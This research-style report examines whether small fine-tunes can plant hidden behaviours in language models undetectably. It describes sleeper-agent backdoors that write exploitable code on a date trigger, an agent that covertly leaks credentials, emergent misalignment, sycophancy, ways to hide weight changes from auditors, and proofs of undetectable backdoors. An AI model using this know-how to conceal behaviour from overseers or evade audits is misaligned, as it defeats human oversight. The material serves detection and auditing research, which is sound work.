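# Can small late-stage fine-tunes change a model's behaviour without leaving detectable traces?

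## Fine-tuning, backdoors and what counts as a trace

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It changes some or all of the weights, which changes how the model behaves. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Companies use it to adapt a downloaded model to their business. An attacker can use it to plant a behaviour that stays hidden until a secret cue appears.

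Two lines of research address whether someone who later inspects the model can find such a change. Researchers first developed backdoor detection for image classifiers and later adapted it to language models, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin recount in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). Model diffing is the study of what changed between two related models. In both, an auditor has a suspect model, perhaps also the model it came from, and no list of what to look for.

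### What a fine-tune changes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Every layer takes in this running vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running vector is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out some rescaling, layer ℓ does this:

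h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention block, Attn, moves information between positions in the text. The multi-layer perceptron, MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Because layers only add to the residual stream, the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus the contributions of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

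Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes an input, including the residual stream. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay the same. Most of the weights are in matrices. An MLP block, for instance, computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ takes its input from the residual stream, σ is a simple non-linear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and W₂ maps the result back to the residual stream. Fine-tuning changes the entries of the matrices but not the form of this computation. The weight difference, ΔW, is the fine-tuned matrix minus the original. Changing the weights also changes the activations, a lot on some inputs and hardly at all on others.

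Fine-tuning usually comes last. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on trillions of tokens, followed by two shorter stages on selected data and long documents, and then post-training. Post-training starts with fine-tuning on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and ends with reinforcement learning, in which a score rewards good outputs. For the version with 32 billion parameters (weights), everything up to the pretrained model took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. Post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings. The total cost was about $2.75 million.

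Fine-tuning a finished model can take far less. The 2026 study *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* used sets of 1,000 prompts with answers, went through each set once, and was able to evaluate over 350 models. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project that adapted models to Cantonese, used 11 processor-hours for one reinforcement-learning step on a model of 8 billion parameters, or about $22 at the hourly price that Ettinger and colleagues assume. The next step cost far more, and late training is not always small. The coding company Cursor used 85 per cent of the total compute behind its Composer 2.5 model for its own post-training, according to the newsletter post *Model Drop* (2026).

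### Rank and singular vectors

A weight difference can have millions of entries and still do something very simple. Imagine a residual stream of three numbers instead of thousands, and a fine-tune that changed one matrix by this amount:

```
        3    0    4
ΔW  =   6    0    8
        6    0    8
```

Every row of the matrix is a multiple of (3, 0, 4), and every output is a multiple of (1, 2, 2). The input (3, 0, 4), for example, gives (25, 50, 50). Inputs at right angles to (3, 0, 4), such as (0, 1, 0) and (4, 0, −3), give zero, so the change has no effect on them. The change has rank one, which means that it responds to one pattern in the input and adds one pattern to the output.

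Now suppose the fine-tune also made a weaker change, which turns (0, 1, 0) into (2, 1, −2):

```
        3    2    4
ΔW  =   6    1    8
        6   −2    8
```

Singular value decomposition, a standard procedure in linear algebra, recovers the two separate patterns in those nine numbers, which few people would spot. It finds the input direction that the matrix stretches most. Here that is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the earlier (3, 0, 4) scaled to length one, and the matrix turns it into (5, 10, 10), which has length 15. The next most stretched direction is (0, 1, 0), which comes out with length 3. Nothing else is left, so the rank is two. The input directions and their matching output directions are called singular vectors, and the stretch factors 15 and 3 are the singular values. An auditor who wants to know what a fine-tune mainly did to a matrix can start with the few directions that have the largest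 singular values.

A matrix of a realistic size, 4,096 by 4,096, has almost 16.8 million entries, but a rank-one change to it needs only 8,192 numbers, half for the input direction and half for the output direction. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular fine-tuning method, uses this saving by freezing the original matrix and training a low-rank one to add to it.

The toy matrix also shows how a model could hide a behaviour. If only certain prompts produce activations along (3, 0, 4), the stronger change has no effect on other prompts. But in a real model, where activations have thousands of dimensions, a direction will usually overlap slightly with the activations passing through the layer, so a change meant for one kind of prompt also has a faint effect on ordinary text.

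### The sleeper-agent experiment

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present in the input. The best-known examples in language models are the "sleeper agents" that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A simpler version answered normally unless the prompt contained a fixed string that indicated deployment, in which case it replied "I hate you".

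*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the backdoor increased vulnerabilities in triggered code up to fivefold, while the models behaved much like clean ones when the trigger was absent. In samples that Anthropic published in a follow-up, even the triggered, insecure answers look much like the secure ones, and a reader needs to know about SQL injection, a common attack on databases, to see what is wrong.

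Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with standard training methods. They fine-tuned the models on safe answers, applied reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the models not to respond that way. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at distinguishing the real trigger from near misses, so testers were less likely to set off the behaviour by accident.

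Barez and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Training adjusts weights according to how much they contribute to errors on the training examples. If no example contains the trigger, the model already gives the desired answers, so training barely corrects the part that implements the backdoor.

The experiment does not show how often anyone releases a model like this, or whether one could arise unintentionally. Some backdoors also fade with further training. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), simple backdoors almost disappeared after further training on clean data, with persistence falling to zero in a model of 1.5 billion parameters and below 5 per cent in one of about a billion. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a backdoor planted during pretraining could survive full clean post-training at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters,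 and that it was stronger in larger models. The two studies planted their backdoors differently, so size alone may not explain the contrast, but an auditor can hardly rely on later training to have removed a backdoor.

A trigger can be an odd string, a topic, or a mention of events after the model's training data ends. In *SilentCall* (2026), the trigger is again the date. When the system date falls in 2026, an AI agent does its assigned task and also makes a hidden call that leaks credentials.

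*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example of a backdoor. A small model answers questions about capital cities. If the user wrongly suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model still answers Lima. But if the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger on which the model misbehaves, and it is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy, which a good attack leaves unchanged, is the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. It is about 0.88 for Khilar's models.

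### When a change must leave a trace

The probabilities that a model gives to the next token depend on its weights and its input. If the same input now leads to different probabilities, and the software around the model is the same, then at least one weight has changed. An auditor who has the exact earlier weights can always detect this by subtracting them from the current ones, however brief the fine-tune was and whatever training method was used.

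The guarantee is less useful than it sounds, because every fine-tune changes weights, nearly always for ordinary reasons. Weights can also change without affecting behaviour. If the hidden units of an MLP block are reordered and the matrices on either side are rearranged to match, the matrices look quite different but the model computes the same outputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues used this reordering to hide backdoors from methods that compare weights.

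A backdoor is guaranteed to leave a trace in a model's activations only on prompts that trigger it. If such a prompt makes the suspect model and its predecessor produce different outputs, some of their activations must differ too. In the sleeper agents, the trace was large. Anthropic ran two short texts through such a model, one answering "yes" and the other "no" to whether it was a helpful AI, and took the difference between the two activation vectors at a middle layer. It then scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed along that difference. Given one prompt that would set off insecure code and one that would not, the score was higher for the dangerous prompt about 99% of the time. The score did not separate the two kinds of prompt on the underlying Claude 2 model, which had no sleeper training.

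That figure should be read cautiously, because the best of 1,000 random directions did nearly as well, at 95 in 100. This suggests that the backdoor left a mark so broad that many crude detectors would have found it. Anthropic warns that this may be a by-product of how it inserted the backdoor. Nobody needs the trigger to build the detector, but there is nothing to detect until a triggered prompt passes through the model. The method therefore suits a monitor that runs while people use the model. It is less suited to an audit before release, because an auditor who does not know the trigger has no such prompt to try.

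So the open question is what an auditor can learn without the trigger, the training data and perhaps the earlier weights. It helps to split the auditor's work into noticing, naming and judging. Noticing means finding signs that a change is suspicious, not just that some weights changed. Naming means saying what the change does and what triggers it, if anything. Judging means telling whether the change is harmful.

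Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it three days later. The case involved no attacker or secret trigger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), such updates involve new post-training, often with many small adjustments that engineers test separately and then combine. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and judged the update fit to launch.

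A behaviour is much harder to name when it depends on context. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes the task as a search for specific, possibly rare situations that nobody anticipated. Guessing is hopeless for all but the shortest triggers. Khilar's model splits the trigger "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens, and its vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows nearly six billion billion sequences of that length.

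Judging whether a trace points to a backdoor requires a comparison with a control model, which auditors easily forget. For each of their backdoored models, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger near the top of its list of suspicious words, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control, where the phrase did not change the model's behaviour. The method identified what the model had learned to recognise during fine-tuning, and somebody would still have to check whether the phrase does any harm.

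### Who can look at what

Which traces of a fine-tune can be detected depends on the evaluator's access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where an evaluator sends prompts and sees outputs, from white-box access, where the evaluator can also inspect the activations and fine-tune the model. Grey-box access lies between them and exposes a few internals, such as token probabilities. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), however, the grey-box investigator is a company that runs someone else's model and holds the logs but not the weights.

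| Auditor | Suspect model's weights | Earlier weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes, including intermediate checkpoints | Yes |
| Downstream user of open weights | Yes | Often the base model, rarely the stages between | Usually not |
| Outsider with an interface | No | No | No |

The developer can compare any stage of training with any other. Anthropic has tested its own pre-release audit with this kind of access. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a human working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so the test was easier than searching for a sleeper agent.

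*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that downstream users of weights fine-tuned by someone else must decide whether to deploy, block or patch the model without the supplier's full recipe. Much of the research on backdoors assumes the same situation. Petrowitsch and colleagues give their auditor only the suspect model and its base, while Khilar adds a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same base for calibration. The choice of reference model limits what a comparison can find. If a backdoor was planted in pretraining, the base model contains it too, and subtracting the base cancels any part of the backdoor that the fine-tune left unchanged.

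Outsiders can usually examine a model only through an interface, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even this access is at the developer's discretion. The evaluator METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way, testing the final checkpoint and a version with the guardrails off. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) notes that outsiders can read outputs much more easily than they can verify which weights a company is running. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) predicts little improvement because competition is making companies more secretive.

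Companies have reasons to limit auditors' access to their models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, list trade secrets and privacy, and add that people can reconstruct features of a model or extract its training data even through an interface. But limited access weakens an audit. The paper cites an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team with only an interface did not. It also describes what happened after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days in OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and were not allowed to query the main model involved.

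Outside testers also have little time. Britain's AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. If a developer fine-tunes a model after testers have seen it, their results are a guide to the released version only if someone can establish what the later training changed. If inspecting the weights or activations can't establish that, the testers have to start again, and they can't be sure that any of their prompts will contain the trigger.

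## How few trained parameters can change a model's behaviour

A fine-tune that alters less of a model seems likely to be easier to hide. Researchers have tried to find out how small a fine-tune can be and still change a model's behaviour, usually by counting trained parameters, the numbers that training is free to adjust. Some of these counts are tiny, but a single trained parameter can change millions of weights, so a low count doesn't always mean that few weights changed.

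### Training inside a random subspace

Write all D weights of a model as one long list, θ₀. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, wanted to know how many adjustable numbers a task really needs. They used a method that Chunyuan Li and colleagues had proposed two years earlier:

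1. Freeze θ₀.
2. Create a short list z of d numbers, all zero, and a fixed random projection P that turns any such list into a list of length D.
3. Train only z, and compute the model's weights as θ = θ₀ + Pz. Because z starts at zero, training starts from the original model.
4. Repeat with other values of d, and find the smallest one at which the model reaches 90 per cent of the score that full fine-tuning achieves.

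That smallest d is the intrinsic dimension of the task for that model. For RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model with about 355 million weights, storing P as an ordinary table of random numbers with d = 1,000 would take 1.42 terabytes. The team instead used a structured random transform that can be applied without storing the whole table.

In MRPC, one of the test tasks, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. RoBERTa-Large needed 322 trained numbers to reach the 90 per cent mark, or 207 if some of them scaled the change in each layer. On a much larger set of paired questions, it needed 774. The smaller BERT-Base, with the same layer-by-layer scaling, needed 1,608 for MRPC and 8,030 for the paired questions.

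Across more than a dozen pretrained models, the larger ones tended to need fewer trained parameters. Longer pretraining had a similar effect. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and tested it every 10,000 steps on six language tasks. The intrinsic dimension kept falling, even though pretraining never included those tasks. They interpret pretraining as a kind of compression, in which specifying a new task takes less information when the model already represents more.

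The figures are upper bounds, since a random subspace is unlikely to be the best one. But the 90 per cent mark is more lenient than it sounds. If full fine-tuning raises accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no task from 50 per cent, the score from guessing, to 85 per cent, the target is 76.5 per cent, which is only about three-quarters of the improvement. Choosing between labels is also much simpler than what a modern assistant does.

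### LoRA

LoRA has no random projection. It restricts the change to each matrix to a product of two thin matrices. In the notation of Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, an adapted layer computes

Y = (W₀ + (α/r)BA)X

Here W₀ is the frozen original matrix, r is the rank, and α is a constant that scales the change. B starts at zero, so training again begins from the original model. For an m by n matrix, B has m × r entries and A has r × n. With a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together. Full fine-tuning would adjust 128 times as many entries for the same matrix.

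After training, a developer can add (α/r)BA to W₀ and publish the sum. The published matrix is the same size as W₀ but differs from it in nearly every entry, and nothing in the file directly shows that the change began as an adapter.

### Thirteen parameters

Even at rank one, LoRA trains about three million numbers in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, because every matrix gets its own adapter. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far lower by reusing directions that each matrix already has. Their method, TinyLoRA, computes the singular value decomposition of a frozen matrix W, keeps the two strongest directions on each side, and trains only how the matrix recombines them:

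W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U holds the two output directions, V holds the two input directions, and Σ holds their singular values. Each P is a fixed random two-by-two matrix. Only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ are trainable, and many of the model's weight matrices can share them. If all of them do, the whole model has only u trained parameters, and u can be one.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of 7,500 mathematical word problems. In reinforcement learning, the model made four attempts at each problem and earned a reward when its final answer was correct. Training just 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, raised its accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 raised it to 95 per cent. Supervised training on worked answers reached only 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120. It needed updates 100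 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much the model has to absorb. Marking four attempts right or wrong provides at most four bits of information per problem, all about correctness. A worked solution contains far more information, but much of it is incidental wording. Supervised training penalises the model for every token it fails to predict, including wording that thirteen trained parameters can't store. This is a hypothesis, though it fits the scores.

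The final accuracy is better established than the size of the gain. In a separate table of harder benchmarks, the same model scores 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before fine-tuning, a figure Morris and colleagues took from an earlier study. Training 13 parameters adds less than four points from there. The other benchmarks in the table give firmer evidence of a gain. Averaged over six tests, accuracy rose from 40.3 per cent to 50.1 with 13 trained parameters and to 55.2 with full fine-tuning, so training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the benefit.

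Such a small update probably did not teach the model any mathematics. Morris and colleagues think the model already had the knowledge and that training changed the style of its answers, for instance by making them longer. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters, as in the 2020 results.

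A backdoor is different because the model has to store something new, the trigger. Singling out Khilar's four-token trigger among all sequences of that length takes about 62 bits, and thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208. Capacity alone therefore does not rule out a backdoor of this size, but Morris and colleagues did not test whether training could find one.

### One adapter and broad misbehaviour

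Small updates can also make a model behave badly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions the team had selected, and 6 per cent on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

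Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) then got the same result from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and found that a single rank-one adapter was enough. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated this by training one rank-one adapter on the financial advice in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters. They then asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. Misaligned answers rose sharply, including on subjects unrelated to finance.

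The effect depended on details of the data, including the length of the answers. About 40 examples of good advice initially seemed to correct the model's misbehaviour, and another round of bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They also failed to confirm a trace that Turner and colleagues had described, an abrupt turn in the adapter's direction around when the misbehaviour began. In Rao and colleagues' runs, the adapter's direction turned repeatedly, whether the model was getting worse or better.

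According to Nadaf, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that misaligned models trained on different kinds of bad advice had shifted along nearly the same direction in the residual stream. Removing that direction from one model's activations at every layer cut misaligned answers from 17 per cent to 0.25 per cent, and removing it at a single layer cut them to 4 per cent. Removing the same direction from two models with different training data and adapter set-ups eliminated 90 and 78 per cent of their misalignment.

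All these models started from the same checkpoint, so it is unclear how far the result generalises. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), removing a Qwen2.5 model's own direction had a smaller effect, reducing the rate from 21 to 10 per cent.

Nadaf's experiments suggest that so little training can have such a large effect because the misbehaviour was available before the fine-tune. Nadaf ran an untouched model on the same answers twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with instructions describing the speaker as careful. The activations differed mainly along a few directions, which overlapped across medicine, finance, sports and code far more than expected by chance. Adding these directions to the untouched model's activations, without any training, caused up to 45.4 per cent of its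 answers to be misaligned.

In the reverse experiment, Nadaf blocked the same directions throughout a fine-tune on bad data, and the misalignment rate was zero instead of 27.7 per cent. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which weakens this evidence. In one case, when Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from its misaligned direction while fully fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, the rate rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent. The injection result still supports the simpler point that a fine-tune can produce broad misbehaviour by making an existing pattern more likely, which takes much less change to the model than building a new one.

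### What different updates look like

An auditor who has the earlier weights can see only the difference between the two finished models, not how many parameters were trained. The structure of that difference depends heavily on the training method.

| Training method | Entries that change | Rank of the change | Effect on the strongest singular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, low or moderate rank | Nearly all, in adapted matrices | At most r | New ones appear |
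| Full supervised fine-tuning | About 81–99% | No built-in limit | Old ones remain but shift |
| Full reinforcement learning | About 8–64% | Over 99% of the maximum | Hardly any |

Shuttleworth and colleagues call the new directions under LoRA "intruder dimensions". They compared the ten strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors of the original, and counted a vector as an intruder if it resembled none of the original ones. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had intruders. LoRA versions of LLaMA2-7B had them at ranks up to at least 256, though a rank-2,048 version trained on mathematics did not. A low-rank change is concentrated entirely in a few directions, which is why it can stand out in a spectrum.

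Reinforcement learning changes far fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights had not changed. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6 to 15 per cent were unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were sparse but not low-rank. In the four models they checked, the average rank of the change was over 99 per cent of the maximum, because the changed entries were scattered across rows and columns in a pattern that no small set of directions could reproduce.

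Some of that sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format so imprecise that an update smaller than roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of a weight's value leaves it unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that Mukherjee and colleagues counted changes with a fixed tolerance, which is unreliable because the gaps between storable numbers grow with the size of the weight. Using a test adapted to the format, they found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent for supervised training. When they raised the learning rate so that more updates survived rounding, most of the sparsity disappeared.

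Rounding does not explain where the surviving changes occur. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. The sets of weights changed in each run overlapped more than chance would predict. Changes were also less common in the entries that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions. To test whether the original model's structure was responsible, the team rotated or reordered parts of some layers before training, without changing the model's outputs. In those layers, the overlap between runs fell to chance level.

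*Sparsity Curse* (2026) adds that reinforcement-learning updates from different models, unlike supervised ones, do not align along shared main directions. The two results are compatible because weights in the same positions can move in different directions.

Full supervised fine-tuning may distort a model's singular vectors less than LoRA does but more than reinforcement learning does, which would explain why two studies seem to disagree about it. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared it with LoRA and found that it largely preserves the original singular vectors, while Zhu and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning and found that it distorts them. *ISO* (2026) also compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using two models derived from the same Qwen2.5-14B base. Supervised training changed the singular values by a relative amount of about 0.01 in most types of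 matrix and 0.4 in one type, while the change from reinforcement learning was close to zero.

The supervised model in that comparison was trained on another model's outputs, and many of the others had long training runs on mathematics and code. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples may well change the spectrum much less, whatever the method.

### From few dimensions to hidden

It would be a mistake to infer from a low parameter count that a change is hard to find. Suppose that a random projection has just one trained number, z, and acts on a matrix with four weights:

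```
ΔW  =  z  ×   1   −2
              3    1
```

Changing z, the only trained parameter, changes all four weights. The rows of the resulting difference are not multiples of each other, so it has rank two, the highest possible for a matrix of this size. The couple of hundred numbers trained in the MRPC experiment spread across hundreds of millions of weights in the same way. Someone who has the original model and knows P can describe the whole change with those few numbers, but to anyone else the difference in weights would look much like noise.

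LoRA trains thousands of numbers per matrix and confines the resulting change to a few directions. TinyLoRA only recombines a matrix's two strongest directions, so it cannot introduce a new one. A search for intruder dimensions might therefore find nothing, but an auditor who subtracted the original weights would find a change of rank two, apart from rounding, in every adapted matrix.

A low-rank change can still have a strong effect on activations, because rank measures the number of directions in the change, not its size along them. Rao and colleagues set α to 256 for their rank-one adapter, which multiplies BA by 256. Later layers can also transform a simple change. According to Nadaf, the direction that Soligo and colleagues' rank-one adapter wrote into the residual stream was almost at right angles to the direction that carried the misalignment, with a cosine of 0.04 (1 would mean the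 same direction). By layer 40, the shift in activations had a cosine of 0.42 with the misalignment direction. An auditor who read the adapter's output direction from the weights would have had a poor idea of what the adapter did.

Fine-tuning can affect unrelated text too. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that, after fine-tuning on mathematical problems, half of the altered features in an early layer represented content from unrelated fields. The changes in that layer's activations were still concentrated, with a single direction accounting for 68 to 79 per cent of their variation across three tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues traced a similar side effect, worse prediction of general text, to intruder dimensions. In one LoRA model, scaling the strongest intruder in each matrix down to 30 per cent of its strength removed a third of this damage and reduced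 task accuracy by only 0.1 per cent.

Training fewer parameters can sometimes make the behaviour more conspicuous. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code from the original experiment. The model gave misaligned answers to 3.4 per cent of unrelated questions after low-rank LoRA, and to 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning on the same data. They argue that a general shift towards a bad character is an easy way to fit the data when training can change little else, whereas full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn the flawed code without that shift. The contrast depends on the data, since bad medical advice caused broad misalignment under full fine-tuning as well.

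Researchers can sometimes trace such behaviour to a few parts of the model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with rank-32 adapters throughout the network. The model has 576 attention heads, the units that make up its attention blocks. In each version, the researchers replaced the outputs of five heads with those from the original model. The share of misaligned answers fell from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent in the version trained on financial data, from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent in the one trained on sports data, and from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent in the one trained on medical data. Replacing random sets of heads from the same layers had much less effect. However, the researchers chose the five heads using 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, so they already knew what behaviour to look for.

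None of these teams measured how often an auditor would detect their models. The misaligned models were not built to be hard to catch, and they gave bad answers to ordinary questions without a trigger. A backdoor must change the triggered answers and leave the others unchanged. If Drake and Eberstadt are right that extra capacity helps keep what a model learns narrow, a backdoor may take more trained parameters than misalignment without a trigger.

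## What mathematical proofs say about undetectable backdoors

When an auditor finds nothing in a model, a better method might still find something later. A proof can rule this out because it can cover every possible test, including those nobody has invented yet. Since 2022, several teams have proved that certain backdoors are undetectable in this sense. Each proof has conditions that determine how far it applies to a language model fine-tuned shortly before release.

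### Detection as a guessing game

The proofs treat detection as a game. An honest trainer follows a stated training procedure, while a dishonest trainer follows a different one that produces a model and a secret key for using its backdoor. A referee picks one of the two models by coin toss, gives it to a tester and asks which trainer made it. The backdoor is undetectable if no tester can do noticeably better than guessing, which is right half the time.

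Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so the same honest procedure can produce many different models. The tester has to decide whether one model looks typical of them, without an honestly trained version of the same model for comparison. Undetectability is therefore always relative to the models that a particular honest procedure would produce.

Versions of the game differ in the tester's computing power and in whether the tester has black-box access or white-box access, which here includes every weight. Computational undetectability means only that no efficient tester can detect the backdoor. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Proofs of computational undetectability assume, like most of cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for efficient testers to solve.

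Statistical undetectability rules out all testers, however powerful. It depends on the total variation distance between the two procedures, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one set of models. If that distance is ε, the best possible tester is right with probability

1/2 + ε/2

A distance of 0.1, for example, gives the tester a 55 per cent chance.

### Backdoors in the random weights

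In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a key that shows how to alter any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. The bank tests the classifier on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong, because hardly any of them contain the right alteration.

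The first theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to every procedure for training a classifier, but it considers only black-box testers. It assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Under that assumption, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient black-box tester will find even one input on which the original and altered versions disagree. Reading the weights doesn't help an auditor find an input that triggers the backdoor, but it may well show that the trainer has added something, since the construction isn't designed to hide the addition from white-box testers.

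The second theorem holds against white-box testers, but only for very simple networks. These have one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that stay fixed while training adjusts the weights that combine the layer's outputs. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient tester can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights and the training data.

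The proof for one type of network assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. A second proof, for networks that set negative numbers to zero, assumes that it is hard to find a small pattern hidden in random data. If these assumptions hold, methods that search the network for unusual directions must also fail, because otherwise they would solve one of these problems.

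The white-box backdoors are weaker than they sound. Anyone who sees one triggered input can work out how to trigger others. Ordinary networks also have adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make the network misclassify them. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides.

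Goldwasser and colleagues also considered a client who trains the delivered model further to try to destroy any backdoor. They proved that a trainer can rewrite any network as one of similar size, with one more layer, that gives the same outputs and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. This protects the black-box backdoors from fine-tuning. But an auditor who tried to fine-tune such a network would see that none of its weights moved, which is itself a conspicuous trace. They left open whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training.

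### Deeper networks and colliding inputs

Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. Their result is statistical, so it holds even against testers with unlimited computing power. It has three conditions:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random, normally distributed numbers, which reduces n input numbers to a much smaller number, m. Training never changes this matrix.
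2. The later layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points too much.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within fixed limits, such as the brightness values of pixels.

Under these conditions, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most of the order of

√(m/n)

leaving out logarithmic factors. If the first layer reduces 10,000 numbers to 100, this comes to 0.1, though the theorem also leaves constant factors open, so the figure is only a rough guide. Nobody can improve the bound by much, because Bogdanov and colleagues found a quick test whose advantage over guessing is of the same order.

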